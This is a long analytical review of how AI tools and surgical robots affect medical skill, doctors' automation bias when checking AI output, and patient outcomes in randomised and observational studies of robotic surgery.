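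AI can also take over work that trainees need to practise. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors, which is the skill they would need if the assistant made a mistake.

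The result was different for trainees in colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also seemed to spend about a minute longer searching, although many of the times were missing. The study covered 6,000 patients but compared only two groups of three doctors. Individual trainees vary widely, so one naturally careful doctor in the AI-trained group could account for much of the difference.

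Both results make sense if learning depends on what the trainee still has to do. A coding assistant can produce the answer before the engineer has thought about the problem. With detection software, the trainee still controls the camera, and the software immediately points out growths they may have missed, as a good teacher would.

### When the old skill matters less

Some lost skills are not worth saving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open an abdomen. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade said, surgeons could deal with many of the same complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some complications still call for open surgery. The emergency procedure that Ryan and colleagues drafted in 2026,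 for example, has somebody open the patient to stop severe bleeding.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this process skill reallocation in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When software reliably spots growths, doctors can put less effort into looking for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. How much skill doctors need to keep depends heavily on how often they have to work without the software.

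An invented example shows how much worse surgeons would have to become at operating by hand before a machine stopped reducing total errors. Suppose they make a serious error in 2% of operations by hand and 1% with the machine, but must fall back on the manual method in 3% of cases. In 10,000 operations, surgeons working only by hand would make 200 serious errors. With the machine, they would make 97 in the 9,700 operations where it works, so the total would reach 200 only if they made 103 in the other 300. Their error rate in those 300 operations would have to rise from 2% to about 34%.

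If *m* is the manual error rate before the machine arrived, *a* the error rate with the machine and *q* the share of cases done without it, the machine's overall gain disappears when the error rate in those cases reaches *a* + (*m* − *a*)/*q*.

| Share of cases done without the machine | Unaided error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 3% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% |

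If surgeons used the machine for half of 10,000 operations, they would make 50 errors in the 5,000 with it and, at the old rate of 2%, 100 in the 5,000 without it. If the unaided error rate rose to 3%, they would make another 50 errors, which would bring the total back to 200 and cancel the benefit. At 4%, patients would be worse off on average than if the hospital had never bought the machine. Either increase could come from a loss of skill too small to notice in a single surgeon.

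Surgical robots are near the top of the table, or off it. Malfunctions force a conversion in about 0.09% of operations, according to the review by Paciotti and colleagues, and bleeding and other reasons lead to further conversions. With the invented error rates, using the machine would still give a lower average error rate even if every fallback failed, as long as fallbacks stayed below about 1% of cases. Colonoscopy is near the bottom. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors there performed 47% of colonoscopies without it. Orzeszko and colleagues cite another setting where doctors could choose whether to use the software and switched it on in only 52.1% of cases.

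A lower average error rate can still hide worse results for the fallback patients. If the unaided error rate in the first example rose to 20%, total errors would fall from 200 to 157, but errors among the 300 fallback patients would rise from six to 60. Those errors may also be more harmful, since a surgeon often takes over because something has already gone wrong. If each error in this group did ten times the usual harm, the overall gain would disappear at an unaided error rate of about 5% instead of 34%.

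### Keeping the skill

Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The best-tested measures are emergency drills like those of Zattoni's and Hübler's teams, which cover only the takeover.

For AI, the usual proposal is regular practice with the software off. Siddique and van de Sande's group both recommend it, but neither cites a trial showing that it prevents deskilling. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the doctors were already working without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies. If AI did make them worse, that unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice might help more if someone watched the recording afterwards and told the doctor what they had missed.

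Changing how doctors look at the screen may be more promising. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* (2026), a company blog post, describes a randomised trial at several centres in which live feedback encouraged endoscopists to look towards the edges of the picture. With the feedback, they found more adenomas without taking longer. The trial did not study doctors whose skill had declined, but the feedback addresses the narrowed gaze that might explain a decline.

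Van de Sande's group also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. This takes little extra effort, and in a combined figure, good results with the software on could mask a fall in unaided detection. But it would not work for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 800 after it. A large department could collect these in a few months, but most endoscopists would need years.

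## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Hospitals usually rely on a person to check an AI system's output, but automation bias weakens that check, even when the doctor's skills are intact. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong output, as when a surgeon trusts a wrong position on a navigation screen. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a surgeon cuts too deep because no alert appeared.

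The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people already made both kinds of mistake with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. It adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives an example in which someone reviews a financial brief drafted by AI. Looking up every figure takes 27 minutes, and missing an error wastes ten hours. Checking everything saves time only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. If the AI is more reliable than that, a reviewer who cared only about time would send the brief out unchecked.

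A missed cancer is far worse than losing ten hours, so doctors should check the software's work even when its error rate is much lower. But they have to check every time, and they rarely catch a mistake. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 40 of which show cancer, and the software misses 2% of cancers. The radiologist would see one of these misses about every 15 months, after reading more than 6,000 other mammograms. Bainbridge's warning about watching displays on which little happens applies here too.

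In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half the estimates had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but about 7% of the time experts abandoned a correct estimate because of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they went wrong.

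People also defer more to a machine when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A surgical team can measure a bone cut with a ruler, but a radiologist who doubts an "all clear" can often do little except look again.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very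 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These numbers are striking, but they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap reflects how much the right advice helped.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The product's errors were real, but the researchers selected cases to include many of them, among them 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking suggested that they also searched the images slightly less when using AI.

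The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software had put three prompts on it. The prompts had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Every reader worked without AI first, so they may also have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round. The study can't rule this out, and it would lower both detection and the readers' false alarms even if the AI had no effect.

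*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the drop on the other three was about twice the overall difference. The training did not stop the faulty advice from lowering scores, though it may have reduced the effect, which the trial could not test because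 it had no untrained group.

Experience may protect doctors better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses, because a false alarm shows an expert where to look, while a miss leaves the whole image to search. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, though each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. The mammography readers who missed cancers, however, had a median of 14 years' experience.

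Doctors don't always follow bad AI advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of experts had scored every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. They often took a poor recommendation and adjusted the fluids or drugs by one step. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance.

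AI advice can improve diagnosis overall even when some of it is wrong. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found that AI led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 1.5%.

### Why two checks don't multiply

To find the share of tumours that a machine and its human reviewer both miss, multiply the machine's miss rate by the reviewer's miss rate on the tumours the machine missed. Suppose the machine misses 2% of tumours and the reviewer, working alone, misses 10%. If the reviewer is as good at finding the tumours the machine missed as at finding any others, both will miss 0.2%, or one tumour in 500. But the reviewer may miss much more than 10% of the tumours the machine missed.

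The invented figures below are for 10,000 patients with a tumour. The machine misses 200 of them.

| How the reviewer performs on the machine's misses | Share caught | Tumours still missed | Final miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as on other tumours | 90% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Looks independently, but these tumours are harder to see | 70% | 60 | 0.6% |
| Looks less closely because the machine reported "clear" | 20% | 160 | 1.6% |

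The rise from 20 missed tumours to 60 comes from shared difficulty, since faint tumours are hard for both software and people to detect, and the further rise to 160 comes from automation bias. A hospital could reduce automation bias by changing how the reviewer works, but shared difficulty calls for different evidence, such as another kind of scan. Even the worst of these results is much better than the 10% miss rate of the reviewer alone. However, the machine finds nearly all the tumours that are detected, and a hospital that advertised a 0.2% miss rate would understate the worst result by a factor of eight.

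Both effects appear in real data. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 (21.7%), close to the rate for the worst reviewer in the table. They gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 readings, but in 81 of these they had also been wrong without it. The AI seems to have led them to abandon a correct answer in only 12 readings, so most of the failures came from cases that were hard for both the AI and the pathologists.

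In the mammography study, automation bias looks more important. Of the cancers the software missed, readers caught 71% on their own and 39% when using it. If a machine missed 2% of cancers, those rates would leave about 0.6% and 1.2% of all cancers undetected.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 examinations for bleeding inside the skull. AI flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist also found 16 of them, but only AI found the other eight. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Missing information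 may be hard for any reviewer to notice.

### When overriding the machine adds errors

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and this matters more as machines improve. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions and orders tests, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

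All the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists. Even so, a generalist who always preferred their own diagnosis to the system's would cut accuracy on these cases from 83% to 36%.

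More selective overriding can do harm too. If a system is 83% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones would fix 68 errors and add 83 in 1,000 cases. Review reduces errors only when *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*, where *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. At 83% accuracy, *c* must be more than about five times *s*. At 98%, it must be more than 49 times *s*. This counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who prevents a few deaths but causes many unnecessary blood tests may still be worthwhile.

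Doctors seem to leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to an AI model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, of the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the group without it. Poor prompting may explain part of why access to the model helped so little.

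*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians sometimes rejected correct AI answers and sometimes abandoned their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. The 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong accepted the AI's correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

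Whether doctors should override the AI depends heavily on the kind of case. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on children with brittle bone disease. A majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76, though a majority is a stronger check than a single radiologist. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their sepsis system with the past treatment of 6,928 patients. The system did better overall than the original clinicians, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Telling doctors always to follow the AI, or always to trust their own judgment, would therefore be wrong for some patients.

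### Which safeguards help

One popular proposal is for doctors to reach their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether diagnosing first protects doctors from it.

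Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's answer may not be enough. Every physician in that study did this. When the AI was wrong and they thought one of its sources supported its answer, they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought no source supported it, they abandoned a correct answer in 2 of 25. A recorded first reading does show where the doctor and the AI disagreed, and a hospital could send those cases to another doctor.

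The clinician can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep its analysis separate from those answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should probably withhold the clinician's answers until the AI has finished its analysis.

Another proposal is to show how uncertain the machine is. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiological society. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue with and without a display of uncertainty. The display raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 seconds to 39. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if the physicians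 still noticed the bad outlines, and neither of these figures measures that. Explanations have a mixed record too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice.

Less forceful advice can also lead to worse decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues showed some physicians only the treatments to avoid, hoping to give them more room to reason for themselves. These physicians chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommendation.

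Planted test cases would address the problem of rare errors. Reviewers would know that a mistake might be coming, and the hospital could measure how many of the planted errors they catch. The best evidence is from outside medicine. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

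A hospital could spot a serious problem with only 20 planted cases. A reviewer who catches 70% of the machine's misses would find about 14 of them, and one who catches 20% would find about four. But the cases have to be as hard to catch as the machine's real mistakes, or a reviewer could do well on the test and badly in practice. Cancers that the hospital's own software missed and later tests confirmed would be better material than invented errors.

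## Are patients harmed less often with the robot than without it?

Malfunction reports have no comparison group, so answering this question requires studies of patients treated with and without the robot. The answer depends on the type of operation. The robot seems to improve rectal cancer surgery when experienced surgeons use it. Patients also bleed less in robotic prostate or bladder surgery than in open surgery. But the robot appears to have made a rare and serious injury more common in gallbladder removal, which surgeons could already do well through small incisions.

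The most reliable comparisons are randomised trials, in which chance decides which method each patient gets. Randomisation stops surgeons from choosing the robot for their easier cases, but they may still be better at one method than the other.

### Rectal cancer

To cure a rectal cancer, a surgeon has to remove it in one piece with the fatty tissue around it. The surgeon works deep in the pelvis, close to the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. Long, rigid laparoscopic instruments are awkward there, especially in a narrow male pelvis, so this is the operation where the robot's wristed instruments are most likely to help.

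A Chinese trial called REAL tested this at 11 hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 1,240 patients to robotic or laparoscopic surgery between 2016 and 2020 and analysed 1,171 of them, according to *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)*. The European Society of Coloproctology summarised the three-year results, published in 2025, in *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026).

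| Outcome in REAL | Robotic | Laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|
| Complication during the operation | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| Complication needing treatment within 30 days | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Conversion to open surgery | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Cancer at the outer edge of the removed tissue | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Median blood loss | 40 mL | 50 mL |
| Median hospital stay after surgery | 7 days | 8 days |
| Cancer back in or near the pelvis within three years | 1.6% | 4.0% |
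| Alive and free of cancer at three years | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Alive at three years | 94.7% | 93.0% |

The difference in overall survival could be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. The robot prevented about one local recurrence for every 40 patients. Patients who had robotic surgery also had better bladder function for at least a year, and the men had better sexual function.

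Only about 30 patients in the whole trial had a local recurrence, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Patients and surgeons also knew which method was used, which could have affected how staff recorded complications. It is less likely to have affected the finding about cancer at the edge of the tissue, because the pathologists did not know. A bigger limitation is that REAL tested the robot only with surgeons who already knew how to use it. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) points out that all the hospitals were high-volume centres and that surgeons had to complete their learning curve before enrolling patients.

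An earlier trial, ROLARR, was closer to ordinary practice. It covered 471 patients at 29 sites in ten countries, and *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* notes that its surgeons had varying experience with the robot. They converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of laparoscopic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, the two groups had similar complication rates, and similar bladder and sexual function at six months. The robotic operations took longer and cost about $1,100 more.

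The difference in conversion rates was larger in ROLARR (4.1 percentage points) than in REAL (2.2), although ROLARR is usually counted as a negative result and REAL as a positive one. ROLARR was too small to rule out chance. The trials' results differ more on complications and function, possibly because of the surgeons' experience.

In *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, Gosavi, Smith and colleagues (2026) pooled REAL with three smaller trials, all from China or South Korea. They estimated that the robot reduces conversions to open surgery from 31 to 13 per 1,000 patients and cancer at the edge of the removed tissue from 66 to 39, and they rated both findings as high-certainty. They estimated complications after surgery at 204 per 1,000 with laparoscopy and 222 with the robot, but the robotic figure could plausibly be anywhere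 from 122 to 371. The fall in complications in REAL may therefore not be repeated elsewhere.

### Prostate and bladder

Two randomised trials have compared robotic with open removal of the prostate. In the Brazilian trial, *Perioperative, Oncological, and Functional Outcomes* (2024), 327 men had surgery. Median blood loss was 250 mL with the robot and about 720 mL with open surgery. After 18 months, 95.4% of the robotic group and 78.8% of the open group had bladder control. Erections recovered sooner after robotic surgery, and the cancer results were similar over three years.

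*Robot-assisted Laparoscopic Prostatectomy versus Open Radical Retropubic Prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016), which reported the Australian trial, found no such difference in urinary or sexual function 12 weeks after surgery. Function was still similar at two years. Something went wrong less often during the robotic operations (2% compared with 8%). But BJU International pointed out that Yaxley performed every open operation and Coughlin every robotic one. The trial therefore compared two surgeons as much as two methods, and randomly assigning the patients could not fix that.

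One weakness of the Brazilian trial is that the nurse who collected its data knew which operation each man had undergone (Matalani, Costa and colleagues, 2025, *Minimally invasive radical prostatectomy versus open radical prostatectomy*). The two trials also defined bladder control differently. The Brazilian researchers allowed one pad a day, and the Australians allowed none. When Matalani and colleagues combined the trials, they found no significant difference in bladder control between the operations.

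The evidence on complications is more consistent. In Brazil, complications occurred in 11.1% of patients who had robotic surgery and 17.3% of those who had open surgery. In Australia, the figures were 4% and 9%. Either gap alone could be due to chance, but when the results are combined, 25 of 328 patients had complications after robotic surgery and 41 of 307 after open surgery. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

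Larger studies of prostate surgery are not necessarily better. Suartz, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative functional, perioperative and oncological outcomes of robot-assisted and open radical prostatectomy*, combined 27 studies of 38,530 patients and found fewer complications with the robot, but they mixed randomised trials with studies in which doctors or patients chose the method. Doctors or patients also chose the method in a Swedish study of 4,003 men, summarised by MDedge (2021). After eight years, the robotic group had a 44% lower rate of death from prostate cancer after adjustment, although the two groups had similar rates of erectile dysfunction (66% and 70%). Such a large effect of the robot on deaths would be surprising, and healthier men or smaller tumours in the robotic group could explain much of the difference.

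Research on bladder removal shows how much the choice of patients can matter. *Comparison of perioperative complications and health‐related quality of life* pooled six randomised and 31 non-randomised comparisons of robotic and open surgery. Both kinds of study found that robotic operations took longer but involved less blood loss and fewer transfusions. Neither found a difference in the share of patients with complications within 90 days. The non-randomised studies also found fewer deaths and shorter hospital stays with the robot, but the randomised trials did not. The trials may have been too small to detect a difference in deaths. The simpler explanation is that, in the non-randomised studies, surgeons chose the robot for patients who were likely to do well anyway.

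The kinds of complication may still have changed. Keenan and colleagues report fewer wound problems, blood clots and readmissions after robotic bladder removal, although the overall pattern of complications was similar.

### Gallbladder removal

Surgeons already removed gallbladders often and safely, so the robot had little room to improve the operation. They most want to avoid cutting or burning the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine and runs close to the parts they have to cut. A severe injury means another major operation to connect the bile ducts directly to the intestine, and 4% to 6.5% of patients die within 30 days of such treatment.

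In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) compared 25,084 robotic operations with 1,001,004 laparoscopic ones between 2010 and 2019, using insurance claims from Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65. They counted bile duct injuries that needed this kind of repair within a year. After adjustment for age, sex, race, other illnesses, diagnosis and year, the rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% without it.

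Overall complication rates were almost identical, at 20.5% and 20.6%. A hospital that tracked only its total rate would not have noticed that an injury which can disable or kill a patient had become three times as common.

Surgeons might have caused more injuries with the robot because they used it for harder cases, and insurance claims don't record how inflamed a gallbladder was. To account for this, Kalata and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects which treatment patients get but should not otherwise affect their outcome. They chose the share of gallbladder removals in the patient's region that surgeons had performed robotically the year before. A patient in a region with many robotic operations is more likely to get one, whether or not the case is difficult. In this analysis, the injury rate was 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it, so the risk with the robot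 was nearly double instead of triple (relative risk 1.88, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.63).

The lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. A third of the robotic operations were planned, compared with 15% of the laparoscopic ones, and the main analysis did not adjust for this. Planned operations had more bile duct injuries with either method, although Kalata and colleagues assumed they were easier. If the robotic group had had the same mix of planned and urgent operations as the laparoscopic group, its injury rate would have been about 0.5%, roughly twice the laparoscopic rate and close to the instrumental-variable result.

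Even that analysis depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. Regions where robots spread quickly may also have had different surgeons or different habits of referral. The claims data also don't show when a surgeon converted to open surgery, and bile duct injuries are more common in those operations. (The paper also gives an overall injury rate of 1.2%, which is higher than the rate for either method, so that figure must be a mistake or include open operations.)

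Some single-hospital studies found the robot as safe as laparoscopy. Kalata and colleagues say those studies came from the surgeons with the most robotic experience. Both findings could be right, since Kalata and colleagues looked at surgeons in general.

A later study, *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, divided patients into three groups by their risk of a poor outcome. In every group, the injury rate was about three times as high with the robot (ratios of 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11). Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery were injured more often (0.47%) than high-risk patients who had laparoscopic surgery (0.33%), which makes it harder to argue that difficult cases explain the whole difference. However, the three ratios are suspiciously similar. A statistical model that applies one ratio to everyone would produce this pattern automatically,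 so the three results may not be independent evidence.

### Cervical cancer

The most worrying result in this field, a harm that nobody in the operating room could have seen, comes from the LACC trial. The trial compared open and minimally invasive removal of the womb and surrounding tissue in women with early cervical cancer. Its designers expected to show that the newer methods were at most slightly worse. Instead, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*, the trial's safety committee stopped it in June 2017 because deaths in the two groups were so uneven.

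*LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) reports the final results for 631 women. After 4.5 years, 85.0% of the minimally invasive group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.0% of the open group. Overall survival was 90.6% and 96.2%, which means about six more deaths for every 100 women in the minimally invasive group.

By the usual short-term measures, the minimally invasive operation would have looked like an improvement. Rychlik, Bedyńska and Querleu (2025), in *Correspondence on "Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer"*, accept that robotic patients lose less blood, go home sooner and have fewer complications than open-surgery patients. A malfunction database would not have recorded the extra deaths either, because the instruments worked as the surgeons intended.

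LACC is much weaker evidence about the robot than about minimally invasive surgery in general. Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations, at most 50, were robotic. A summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine* says that results were similar for laparoscopic and robotic surgery. But at the trial's overall rates, 50 robotic patients would have had seven or eight recurrences or deaths in 4.5 years, compared with two among 50 open patients. With numbers that small, robotic surgery could have been a good deal better or worse than laparoscopic surgery without the trial showing it.

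Critics have also questioned the surgeons' skill. To take part, a centre had to submit two unedited videos and the results of at least ten minimally invasive operations. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, a position paper from European specialists, objects that nobody knows how the organisers judged the videos or how many surgeons they rejected, and notes that all the recurrences came from 14 of the 33 centres. Some teams may have operated badly, but an average centre contributed only about ten women to the minimally invasive group, so some centres would have had no recurrences by chance alone.

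Two trials are now comparing robotic with open surgery directly, and neither has results. ROCC plans to enrol 840 women. It will compare how many are alive and free of cancer after three years, according to Leitao and Walker's *ROCC/GOG-3043* (2025). The registry entry, GOG Foundation's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*, gives August 2028 as the completion date. The other trial, RACC, began in 2019 and in 2026 was still recruiting towards its target of 800, according to the registry copy at Syfrah. Until one of them reports, Ramirez and Coleman's advice that open surgery should be the standard seems right for robotic surgery too, because it closely resembles a method with worse survival.

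### Errors removed and added

Robotic hysterectomy for other conditions may also make one problem less common and another more common. Keenan and colleagues report that 2.5% of patients had another operation within 30 days of robotic surgery, compared with 4.1% after open surgery. But the stitched wound at the top of the vagina reopened in about 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery, compared with 0.64% to 1.35% after laparoscopic surgery. These figures come from separate groups of patients and could easily reflect differences between the groups.

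In the table, the ratings for rectal cancer follow Gosavi and colleagues. The others are looser judgements.

| Operation and comparison | Errors reduced | Errors increased | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal cancer, robotic or laparoscopic | Cancer at the edge of the tissue, conversions, probably local recurrence | None shown | High for edges and conversions, moderate for recurrence; mostly expert hospitals in East Asia |
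| Prostate removal, robotic or open | Blood loss, probably complications | None shown | Moderate; two randomised trials of about 300 men each |
| Bladder removal, robotic or open | Blood loss and transfusions | None shown | Moderate; six randomised trials, with no overall fall in complications |
| Gallbladder removal, robotic or laparoscopic | None shown | Bile duct injury | Moderate; very large studies without random assignment |
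| Early cervical cancer, minimally invasive or open | Blood loss and short-term complications | Recurrence and death | High for minimally invasive surgery as a whole, low for the robot |
| Other hysterectomy, robotic or either alternative | Repeat operations (against open surgery) | Reopened wounds (against laparoscopic surgery) | Low; separate groups of patients |

How much the robot helps depends largely on what it is compared with. Patients lost about 470 mL less blood in robotic prostate surgery than in open prostate surgery, but 10 mL less in robotic rectal surgery than in laparoscopic rectal surgery. Most of the difference in prostate surgery probably comes from the small incisions, which a surgeon could make without a robot.

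Direct comparisons with laparoscopy tend to favour the robot less. Rychlik and colleagues cite ROBOGYN-1004, a randomised trial in women with gynaecological cancers, which did not find fewer severe complications with the robot than with ordinary laparoscopy. For the prostate, *Ten-year functional and oncological outcomes of a prospective randomized controlled trial* (Checcucci, De Cillis and colleagues, 2024) found similar bladder control, potency and cancer results ten years after either operation, although more of the robotic patients were completely dry. A hospital that already offers good laparoscopic surgery should therefore expect less benefit from a robot than a hospital that still operates mainly through large incisions.

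But the robot may also let surgeons avoid open surgery in patients for whom laparoscopy is too difficult. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which the robot reduced conversions to open surgery most for tumours low in the rectum, where the odds were 90% lower. Kalata and colleagues doubted that there was a similar benefit in gallbladder surgery, because robotic patients were less likely than laparoscopic patients to have an inflamed gallbladder. But some robotic patients might otherwise have had open surgery, since the open share of operations in their data fell from 24.4% to 17.0% between 2010 and 2019 while the laparoscopic share rose slightly.

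### The cost of learning

A surgeon's early cases are usually the most dangerous, and experienced surgeons become beginners again when they start using a new machine. Keenan and colleagues cite estimates that surgeons need 150 to 250 robotic prostate removals to become proficient, and report that injuries to major blood vessels are concentrated in the first 50. Trials like REAL leave out this learning period, while insurance claims include these early operations, even those by surgeons who tried the robot a few times and gave up.

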